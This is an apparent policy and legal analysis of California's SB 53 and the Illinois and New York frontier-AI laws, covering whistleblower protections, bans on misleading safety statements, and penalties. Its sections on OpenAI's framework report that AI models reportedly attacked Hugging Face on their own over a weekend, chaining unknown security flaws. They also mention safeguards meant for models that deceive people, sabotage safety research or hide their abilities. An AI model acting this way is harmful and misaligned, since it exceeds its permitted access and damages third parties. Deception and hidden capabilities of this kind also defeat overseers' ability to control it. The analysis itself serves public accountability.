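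Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly committee, officials must refer calls to the appropriate authority and keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential during the initial review. This rule doesn't clearly extend beyond the initial review, but the Institute overlooks it when it says outside channels have no confidentiality requirements. Reports from covered employees are also exempt from public-records requests.

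It isn't clear what the Attorney General would do with a report of a danger that breaks no law. He can forward it to the Legislature, the governor and other agencies, as he can with an incident report. But as the Institute points out, he has no clear mandate to intervene in such a case.

The Attorney General's yearly summary of employee reports, which begins in January 2027, must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

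The summary need only include reports that covered employees made under SB 53's whistleblower chapter. A payroll clerk's report under the general law can be left out, and reports made inside a company or to a federal authority may never reach the Attorney General. A low number in January could therefore mean that there was little to report, or that few people knew about the channel or trusted it. Ganz and Koch want agencies to publish the outcome of cases and how long they took, which would make the figures more useful.

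### Contracts and notices

A frontier developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1107.1. The ban on enforcement should also cover agreements that staff signed before 2026. Developers also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a violation under section 1102.5.

Like Grassley's federal bill, these rules don't protect the public criticism that Kokotajlo wanted to be free to make. The definition of a covered employee refers to someone who *is* responsible for safety risks and doesn't mention people who have left, so a company might argue that section 1107.1 doesn't cover former employees. Grassley's bill avoids this argument by naming them.

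Developers must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. They can post a notice in every workplace, with an equivalent for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. A company that chooses written notices has to decide who is covered. That would reduce uncertainty for the people who receive one, but anyone who doesn't might wrongly assume they have no rights.

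### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation and response, so the process has to let the company reply to someone it can't identify.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This makes it harder for managers to hide a complaint and for directors to claim later that they never heard about it. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but the statute doesn't expressly forbid the company from doing so.

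The statute does not define "reasonable" either. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a company could put the reporting channel under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive whom employees might want to report. Ganz and Koch propose a channel independent of management and the legal department, ideally controlled by the board.

The details of an anonymous report may also reveal who wrote it if only a small safety team can use the channel. The Institute notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to find out. Opening the channel to all staff would make the writer harder to identify, but companies might not do so. The Institute thinks section 1102.5 would protect any employee who used the channel to report a violation, since the report would go to someone with authority to investigate.

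The channel and the protection against retaliation also use different tests. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but is protected under section 1107.1 only with reasonable cause to believe the report. Suppose an engineer misreads a test result and honestly but carelessly reports a danger that isn't there. The report is a proper use of the channel, but if the company works out who sent it and fires the engineer, the engineer has no remedy under section 1107.1. Using the good-faith test for both would close this gap.

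### If the company retaliates

Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, section 1107.1 shifts the burden of proof to the company in the same way as Grassley's bill. (The section refers to a "proscribed" activity, but it must mean a protected one.) The Institute says the same burden applies when any other employee sues over a report of a violation.

Ganz and Koch want the law to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, a rule they take from an earlier bill, SB 497. Section 1107.1 contains no such presumption.

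A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order, for example to get their job back while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rule. When deciding, it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The company can't suspend the order by appealing, but it can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

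This may be the most useful remedy in the section, because a retaliation case can take years and few people can afford to go that long without pay. An order restoring someone's job might also help a foreign worker whose visa depends on that job.

If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay the employee's reasonable legal fees. The section does not give companies a right to recover fees from employees who lose.

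Luskin notes that section 1107.1 doesn't mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, sets no deadline for suing, and doesn't prevent companies from sending disputes to private arbitration. The Institute reads the section as carrying the Labor Code's existing remedies, and the section preserves remedies under other laws. Luskin agrees that California workers can also sue at common law over a dismissal that violates public policy. An employee who won would therefore probably recover lost pay, but might first have to argue about which law provided it. The state can also fine a company for retaliation, but the maximum of $10,000 is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

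### Three people, three reports

Consider three people in California who work with the same large frontier developer. One evaluates the safety of its models, another runs its payroll, and the third is a tester employed by an outside company. Each learns of three problems:

- The developer lost control of a model, which injured a technician, and let the 15-day deadline pass without reporting it.
- An unreleased model gives expert help with nerve agents. The developer plans to release it, which would break neither the law nor its own framework.
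- A published safety document claims that 30 people monitor the developer's models, when the real number is four.

The table shows whether state whistleblower law prohibits the developer from retaliating against each person listed. Each person reports to the California Attorney General and has reasonable cause to believe what they report.

| | Unreported incident | Lawful but grave danger | Misleading safety document |
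|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Yes, under both sections | Yes, under section 1107.1 | Yes, under both sections |
| Payroll employee | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| Outside tester | No | No | No |

The general law usefully covers everyone, since the payroll employee might be the first to notice the false staffing figure. But if she hears about the nerve-agent results from a colleague and reports them, she has no protection. Only the evaluator is protected for reporting that danger, though not for reporting it to OES or a newspaper.

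Outside testers are in the weakest position, although finding problems may be their whole job. Section 1102.5 may stop a testing company from firing an employee for reporting the developer's violations, because the Assembly committee's summary of that section doesn't limit it to violations by the employer. But the developer could stop hiring the testing company, so the testing company would have reasons to discourage reports.

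### Illinois

The Illinois act, which takes effect in January, copies California's rules on covered employees, contracts, notices and the anonymous channel. It also protects reports to the state's emergency management agency, which receives incident reports, so covered employees can tell that agency about a danger that breaks no law.

The act forbids retaliation but omits California's clauses on the burden of proof, temporary court orders and legal fees. It sets no fine for retaliation and gives employees no private right to sue under it, so the act alone would leave a victim without a remedy.

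The state's general Whistleblower Act fills much of the gap. It protects an employee who believes in good faith that an employer's practice is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The danger doesn't have to involve 50 deaths, and the employee doesn't have to work in safety. The payroll employee in the example could therefore report the nerve-agent results to a government agency or her manager. The good-faith standard also helps the engineer who honestly misread a test result. Morrison Foerster mentions only the rules for covered employees in its summary of the new act, so a reader could easily miss this broader protection.

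The legislature also added a clause to the Whistleblower Act that bars retaliation against an employee for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the new AI law. The Act's main clauses specify who must receive a report, but this one doesn't. Read literally, it would protect an employee who told a newspaper that a developer had hidden an incident. Ganz and Koch consider protection for public disclosure unprecedented in the United States. A court might decide that the legislature meant the same recipients as in the main clauses, so an employee would be unwise to rely on the literal reading until a court has ruled.

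The AI act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from public-records law any covered employee's report "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers how the act relates to other laws. A court would probably correct the error, but people who report in confidence shouldn't have to depend on that. Illinois doesn't require a yearly summary of employee reports.

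### New York

New York's RAISE Act originally included a whistleblower section. According to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), section 1422 of the bill would have protected employees who told their employer or the Attorney General about a substantial risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would also have required workplace notices, let employees ask for temporary court orders, and set penalties of up to $10,000 for retaliation.

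That section does not appear to have become law. Section 1422 of the enacted version deals with incident reporting instead, and San Francisco Public Press reports that New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law. (The California Assembly committee wrote in September 2025 that RAISE protected both employees and contractors, but it linked to an earlier version of the bill.)

The existing law, section 740 of New York's Labor Law, is broader than the section that lawmakers dropped. It protects workers who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute for Law & AI says the law extends to contractors and can cover serious harm to even one person. In New York, the payroll employee in the example could report the nerve-agent results. An independent contractor who tested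 the model probably could too, but it is less clear that an outside company's employee could claim protection against the developer.

Section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, so New York doesn't protect going to the press either. Before going to a public body, a worker must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger. California has no such requirement, so an employee there can go straight to the Attorney General.

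Workers can't simply choose the state with the best law. The Institute notes that California's Labor Code governs people whose employment contracts are under California law, which will include most staff at companies based there. An engineer in San Francisco who isn't a covered employee therefore has no state whistleblower protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, even though a colleague in the New York office could report it safely.

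## When is a company's statement about safety unlawfully false?

An employee who wants to report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk has to judge what the law counts as misleading, which is harder than telling whether a company has missed a deadline.

SB 53 has two bans on false statements, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The first forbids every frontier developer from making "materially false or misleading" statements about how much catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. The second applies only to large frontier developers and forbids such statements about how they implement or comply with their own frontier AI frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

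The bans cover statements in any form. A statement in a system card could violate them, and so could one in a post by the chief executive, testimony to legislators or a confidential report to OES. But the bans cover a narrow subject, because the statute defines catastrophic risk tightly. A company that lied about how its chatbot affects teenagers would not violate SB 53, although it might well violate other laws.

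### What "material" and "misleading" mean

SB 53 defines neither word, so a court would probably borrow from older laws that use them. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact left out of a document for shareholders is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Federal Trade Commission considers a claim material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choices.

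Each of these tests depends on a particular person's decision, but SB 53 doesn't specify whose. The Legislature's findings refer to giving "the government and the public" accurate information, so a fact is probably material if it would matter to an official or an ordinary reader trying to judge the risk. A wrong release date would rarely be material, but a claim that 30 people monitor a company's models when only four do probably would be.

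A statement can be true and still mislead. Suppose a system card says that independent experts tested a model for biological weapons risks before release. They did, but they had two days with an earlier, weaker version, and they told the company they couldn't draw any conclusions. A reader would think outsiders had checked the released model and found nothing alarming.

The Supreme Court distinguished such half-truths from silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a case about statements to investors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake. He tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing about it. If SB 53 works the same way, a company that said nothing about outside testing would not have made a misleading statement. A large developer would still break a different rule, because its transparency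 report must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved.

A warning can also mislead if it describes a problem as possible when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over filings that described security failures as possible when the company allegedly already knew of a serious one. An AI company would have the same problem if it warned that its models "could" escape from a test environment after several had done so.

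Much of what developers publish about catastrophic risk is opinion. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), another investor case, a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the speaker omits facts about how they formed it. For example, "We believe this model poses no catastrophic risk" implies that somebody has looked into the question. Courts usually treat a claim such as "we take safety extremely seriously" as too vague to be false.

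SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A redaction therefore differs from a half-truth because readers usually know that something is missing.

### The good-faith exception

The good-faith exception applies only if the company believed its statement and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. It doesn't cover a company that was honest but careless, or one that had respectable evidence for a statement it didn't believe.

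Legislators added the exception late, between the bill's first passage through an Assembly committee and its return in September 2025. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the exception among changes made in that period "to address opposition concerns". The 5 September version of the bill included it.

The best argument for the exception is that the science is immature. A company may test a model carefully, report that it gives little help with pathogens, and learn a month later that someone has found a way to get much more help from it. If the company could be fined for the original report, its lawyers would tell it to publish as little as possible next time, which would defeat the purpose of a law meant to produce information.

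Critics can reply that outsiders can sometimes show that a statement was wrong, but rarely what the company believed, because that evidence is mostly inside the company. The good-faith exception may also reward a company for skipping tests, since it can sincerely believe a model is safe if it never ran the test that would show otherwise. The reasonableness requirement limits this tactic, because a company with thousands of engineers would struggle to explain why it skipped an obvious test. SB 53 doesn't specify who must prove good faith. Courts often require defendants to prove that an exception applies, and requiring that here would answer much of the criticism.

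On balance, the exception seems sensible for predictions and test results. It is harder to justify for simple facts about the company, such as whether a test took place. But a company could rarely make a reasonable mistake about such facts, so the exception shouldn't protect many false statements about them.

SB 53 does not expressly require a company to correct a statement that was reasonable when it was made. If new evidence shows that a system card is badly wrong, the company could argue that it made the statement only once, on the day of publication. Repeating the statement after the evidence emerged would be much riskier.

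### New York and Illinois

New York's ban is almost identical to California's, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It has the same good-faith exception, and the state does not have to prove that the company knew its statement was false.

The *Guide to the RAISE Act* says an earlier version of the act forbade large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in, or regarding, documents about safety protocols and incidents. The amended act, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, is stricter in that it covers careless statements as well as deliberate lies, and it also covers statements unrelated to a required document. But it no longer mentions omissions, so a company that leaves something out may have a better defence than before.

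Illinois uses the same wording and, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, also has a good-faith exception. Its ban on misleading statements about a framework starts a year before the duty to have one. The ban should still matter in 2027, because the Illinois General Assembly defined a framework as a company's documented protocols for catastrophic risk, whether or not Illinois requires them. A company that lied about following the framework it published for California could therefore break Illinois law.

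The larger difference is that Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor must report each year on whether a large developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that contains both the framework duty and the ban on misleading statements, and must describe any material deviations. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its framework.

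### Breaking a promise and lying about it

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, and failing to do so is a separate violation from making a misleading statement. New York has the same rule, and Illinois will from 2028. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model before release:

| What the company does | Breaks its framework? | Makes a misleading statement? |
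|---|---|---|
| Skips the test and admits it | Yes | No |
| Skips the test and says it took place | Yes | Yes |
| Runs the test but hides a bad result behind a favourable summary | No, unless the framework promised accurate reporting | Yes |

The good-faith exception applies only to statements. A company that honestly misreads its own framework and skips a required test still breaks the law, although the state may treat the violation as less severe. The duty to follow the framework is therefore stricter than the rule against false statements, but only if the framework contains a clear promise.

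The law exposes a company to greater liability if its safety framework makes specific promises, even though a specific framework is more useful than a vague one. For example, one company might promise not to release any model that passes a named biology test until outside experts have approved its safeguards, while another promises to apply "mitigations appropriate to the risk". If both release equally dangerous models without consulting anyone, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The second can also say that it complied with its framework, which would be hard to disprove.

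Companies also have reasons not to make their frameworks too vague. A framework must cover all ten subjects on SB 53's list, and a large developer can be penalised for publishing one too thin to comply. Customers and journalists can also compare frameworks. New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's, since a framework there must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster treats the two requirements as identical, but a New York court might give the extra words some weight.

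A company can also weaken its framework openly. Under SB 53, it must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. The act doesn't explicitly require publication before the change takes effect, so a company might relax a promise, release a model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later. A court might reject this, because the act also requires the company to publish the framework it follows.

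A company could also keep both a modest framework written for the statute and a more ambitious voluntary policy. Breaking the voluntary policy would not violate the framework duty, but falsely claiming to follow the policy could still be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of these rules came in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying and controlling dangerous capabilities.

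The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The framework required special safeguards for models at the High level in cybersecurity, in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

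OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, had not shown this ability. But OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model.

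Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan or updated it before the release.

Ambiguity in the framework is a better defence to a charge of making a false statement than to a charge of failing to follow the framework. If OpenAI said it had complied, and honestly and reasonably read the framework as it claims, the good-faith exception would protect the statement even if a court later preferred the Midas Project's reading. The exception would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, so on that charge a court would have to decide what the framework required.

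SB 53 provides no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. In contract law, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. Courts tend to read unclear laws that impose penalties in favour of the accused, because people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. Either approach could apply to a framework, since the company writes it and the state punishes the company for breaking it. The contract approach seems fairer here because OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity at any time. Favouring the company would also give every developer a reason to write unclearly.

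OpenAI did not need to amend its framework unless the clarification narrowed the promise instead of only explaining what the framework already meant. If it did narrow the promise, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI should have published an amended framework with its reasons. A paragraph in a safety report for one model might not be enough.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI said that indirect tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It admitted it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project said that OpenAI therefore couldn't be sure the ability was absent, and noted that an earlier, less advanced model from OpenAI had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A state lawyer would have to show more than uncertainty. Much would depend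 on whether the framework required OpenAI to prove the ability was absent or only to act once tests had found it.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. There has been no public sign of a penalty or a court ruling on the allegation. An investigation could be continuing or have ended without public notice, so the lack of a known outcome doesn't mean that OpenAI was right. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan.

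### Had OpenAI's models reached "Critical"?

The Hugging Face breach in July raised a more serious question about the same framework. The framework's highest cybersecurity level is "Critical", and OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached it until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, describes two ways for a model to qualify. It can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them by itself. Or it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target with no human guidance beyond a general goal.

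Calvin thought that at least one model in the breach, an unreleased system, appeared to meet the definition. Johnston said that a plain reading suggested the models did, since they worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he said this could be disputed, because the first route refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the attack might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

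That doubt applies only to the first route. The second route fits the breach better because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could still dispute whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target or whether the attack strategy was new.

When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models had reached the Critical level, a spokesperson did not answer directly, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. A false denial could have been unlawful under SB 53, but declining to answer is not a misleading statement. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the breach did not reach the Critical level, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. SB 53 does not give the public a right to such an explanation on request.

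If OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework to satisfy SB 53, the law has required it to comply with that framework since January 2026. Nolan's July article calls the framework a voluntary commitment, but in that case only the choice of its contents was voluntary. Continuing to develop a model that had reached the Critical level, without the promised safeguards, would then have been a violation, even though OES had concluded that the breach was not a reportable incident. The duty to follow the framework can therefore cover dangerous events that the reporting rules miss.

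Such a case would depend heavily on who decides that a model has reached a threshold. If a framework commits the company to stop development when a model *has* a certain ability, a court can examine the evidence itself. If the commitment applies when the company *determines* that the model has the ability, the company can avoid the duty by delaying that decision. The delay might still break a promise to assess its models properly, but that is harder to prove.

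The breach also weakened OpenAI's argument from February that the extra safeguards weren't required. By OpenAI's own reading, they apply when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as High, and the models reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were, though the public evidence didn't establish that they were missing.

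### Other laws that cover the same statements

SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts leave other legal duties in place. Consumer protection law is probably the most useful of them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against material claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta relied on it when he sued OpenAI in November. These laws have no $500 million revenue threshold and are not limited to catastrophic risk. But consumer cases usually concern claims that affect what people buy, so a misleading report that only OES reads would fit them poorly.

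The main federal rule against securities fraud applies even when a private company sells shares, but an investor suing under it must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. A company that sells shares to the public also faces a stricter rule for its registration statement, the document that describes the company to buyers. It is generally liable for a material misstatement there even if it made an honest mistake. An AI developer that exaggerated its safety controls in that document could face shareholder claims much larger than any state fine. But the misstatement must matter to investors, who may care about a danger to the public only if it threatens the company's value.

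A federal statute, Section 1001 of Title 18, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction, even if the speaker is not under oath. It could apply to an executive who lied to a federal agency about test results. It would not normally cover a false report to OES, a state agency. Prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, which makes a conviction much harder to obtain than a fine under SB 53, but they can charge individuals as well as companies.

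### Does the ban violate free speech?

A developer accused under SB 53 could argue that the First Amendment protects what it says about a disputed scientific question. Falsehood alone does not defeat that argument. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, and six justices agreed that false statements can have constitutional protection. But those justices did not question ordinary laws against fraud or lying to federal officials.

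The ban is easiest to defend under the Constitution when it applies to commercial speech, which is not protected if it is misleading. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, because they made factual claims about the company's own business to potential customers. A system card is closely comparable to those statements. The decision was 4–3, and the US Supreme Court agreed to review it but dismissed the case without deciding the question.

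Political speech is harder to regulate. If a chief executive told a Senate hearing that fears of catastrophe were exaggerated, fining them for an unreasonable statement would look like punishment for joining a public debate. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about political candidates, even though the ban covered only falsehoods told knowingly or recklessly. That court's rulings don't bind California, but SB 53 would be easier to challenge on this point than Ohio's law was, because it can punish an honest mistake.

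In *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to sue fundraisers who had misled donors about how much of their money went to charity, but stressed that the state had to prove deliberate deception by clear and convincing evidence. SB 53 doesn't require deliberate deception or set that standard of proof. A court could uphold the ban by limiting it to factual claims that a company makes about its own models and practices, which seem to be what the Legislature had in mind.

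Companies could separately challenge the duty to publish a framework, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably gone too far when it required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. Companies could argue that deciding which AI risks are catastrophic is as controversial as defining those terms. California could answer that its law already defines catastrophic risk, and that a framework describes engineering and management practices, not opinions about what other people should be allowed to say.

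If a court struck down the publication duty, SB 53's severability clause should keep the ban on misleading statements in force. Developers could then avoid most of the ban's effect by publishing less.

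## What are the penalties, and have they been used?

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for misleading people about catastrophic risk. SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, sets the same maximum for three other violations: failing to publish or send the state a required document, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. The amount depends on "the severity of the violation", but the act has no scale for severity.

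In New York, a first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
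| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who can sue for these fines | Attorney General only | Attorney General only | Attorney General only |
| Fine for retaliation | Up to $10,000, under the Labor Code | None in the act | None in the act |

SB 53's penalty section doesn't cover its whistleblower rules, so California's fine for retaliation comes from older parts of the Labor Code. A large developer risks a fine 100 times bigger for hiding an incident than for firing the engineer who reported it, although the engineer can also sue.

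New York's AI office can also fine a company $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration. It can impose the fine after a hearing, without going to court. A company that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000, plus its unpaid share of the office's running costs.

### Who may sue?

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the main fines. If thieves used a stolen model to rob a bank, the bank could not sue the developer under these acts and would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence. California's OES, which receives the incident reports, cannot sue or fine anyone either.

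Giving one official this power keeps companies from facing hundreds of lawsuits over terms that no court has interpreted. But nobody else can enforce the fines if that official is too busy, too cautious or too friendly to the industry to act.

California's fine also applies only to large frontier developers, so SB 53 gives smaller ones duties but no fine for ignoring them.

The state may still be able to fine smaller companies under California's unfair competition law, because courts generally let it treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. That law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and district attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under it. A small developer would argue that the Legislature deliberately spared it from fines, but the state could answer that SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law.

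### How would a court count violations?

The maximums apply to each violation, but the acts give little guidance on what counts as one. SB 53 penalises a developer that "makes a statement" or "fails to report an incident", so the natural reading is that each false statement and each unreported incident is a separate violation. On that reading, a company could face up to $10 million for hiding ten reportable incidents, or up to $3 million for making the same false claim in a system card, a blog post and testimony to legislators.

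Breaches of a framework are harder to count. Suppose a company promises that outside experts will test every new model, then releases four models without outside testing and sells them for 100 days. The state could count one broken promise, four untested models or 400 days of sales (100 for each model). Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the state argue for a higher number. The company could reply that legislators who want a daily fine usually write one, as New York's did for unregistered developers.

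California courts have counted violations generously in consumer cases. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), which involved door-to-door encyclopaedia sellers, the state's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people the sellers had misled. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

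A court is unlikely to count a separate SB 53 violation for each victim. If it did, a false system card read by a million people could bring a fine of $1 trillion. Legislators surely did not intend that, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would surely prevent it. Counting each victim makes more sense under a law with a maximum fine of $2,500 per violation.

The New York and Illinois laws are also ambiguous, because a "subsequent" violation could mean one that happens after a court has penalised the first, or any later one. If the state proved ten violations in a single lawsuit, the maximum penalty would be $10 million on the first reading and $28 million on the second.

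### Why did the maximum fines fall?

An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum fine of $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cut to $1 million among the concessions to opponents in the bill's last months. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it.

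New York made a similar cut after its legislature passed the RAISE Act. Before the amendments, a developer risked up to $10 million for its first violation and $30 million for each later one. The amendments cut both figures by 90 per cent. Morrison Foerster says this change brings New York closer to California and that the amendments as a whole may make it easier to comply in several states. Easier compliance is a good reason to match definitions and deadlines but a weaker reason to match fines, since a company that complies doesn't pay them.

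A better argument for low fines is that the duties are new and vague. Nobody yet knows what a court will consider a material statement or an adequate framework, so even a careful company may guess wrong. With low fines, the state can still test the law in court, and companies have less reason to cut back on what they promise and publish.

Critics can reply that courts in both states can already impose less than the maximum, and that the good-faith exception protects reasonable mistakes in public statements. A low maximum mainly helps companies that have behaved badly. It may also discourage enforcement, because a state might spend more on lawyers and expert witnesses than it could recover.

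The cut was also larger than it looks because California raised the revenue threshold at the same time, from $100 million to $500 million. For a developer just above the threshold, the maximum fine would have been about 10 per cent of yearly revenue under the earlier terms and is now about 0.2 per cent. The percentage is lower for developers with higher revenue.

### Is $1 million enough to deter a violation?

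A fine deters a company motivated purely by money only if the expected fine is greater than what the company gains by breaking the rule. The expected fine is p × F, where F is the fine and p is the probability that the state detects and penalises the violation.

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is 0.005 per cent, or about 26 minutes of sales. Suppose this company skips a week of promised outside testing to release a model sooner. Its average weekly revenue is about $385 million. If the early release adds 1 per cent to one week's revenue, and serving the extra customers costs little, the company gains about $3.8 million.

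If the company thinks it has a one in ten chance of paying the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $38 million to deter the company. Better detection alone wouldn't deter it, because even if the company were certain to pay $1 million, the fine would be less than its gain.

At the same odds of being caught, the $10 million maximum in the earlier version of SB 53 would have meant an expected fine of $1 million, and New York's $30 million maximum would have meant $3 million. Neither would have deterred the company. But with a $10 million fine, the state could have deterred it by raising its chance of being caught to about 40 per cent. Since the maximum was cut, better detection alone can no longer deter this kind of violation.

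The expected fine is more likely to exceed the cost of complying when a duty is cheap to perform. An incident report requires only a short description, so filing one might cost $20,000 in staff and legal time. An expected fine of $100,000 easily justifies that expense if the company cares only about the cost of filing. But the company may worry much more about what could follow, such as an investigation or a lawsuit. SB 53 reduces that worry by keeping reports confidential.

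From January 2027, a company that hides a single incident could violate the law in all three states. The combined maximum penalty would be $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. For the company in the example, $7 million is only 0.035 per cent of yearly revenue.

### What does the sum leave out?

A fine under SB 53 normally requires a lawsuit, and a public finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk could cost it far more than $1 million. A hospital or government department might choose another supplier, and investors might worry about what else the company had hidden. But there is little evidence yet of how much customers care, and those who depend on one company's model may not be able to switch quickly.

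Private lawsuits can add to a company's costs. On 29 September 2026, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face breach (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Private plaintiffs can't collect SB 53's fines, but proof that a company broke a safety law can help an injured person show that the company was negligent.

Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents and let its opponents question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in California's own case against OpenAI could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". A company with embarrassing records may fear discovery more than any fine. But Myrow notes that the public may learn little if the parties settle before trial.

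The court could also order a company to change how it tests its models, but the state would have to seek that order under another law because SB 53's penalty section mentions only fines. If the order delayed a release by a month, it would cost the company in the example far more than the maximum fine.

Most of these costs arise only if somebody discovers the violation, so, like the fine, they depend on p. Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme in his office early in 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Staff who understand AI should improve the odds of detection, but most of the evidence they need is inside the companies.

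### Has anyone paid a fine?

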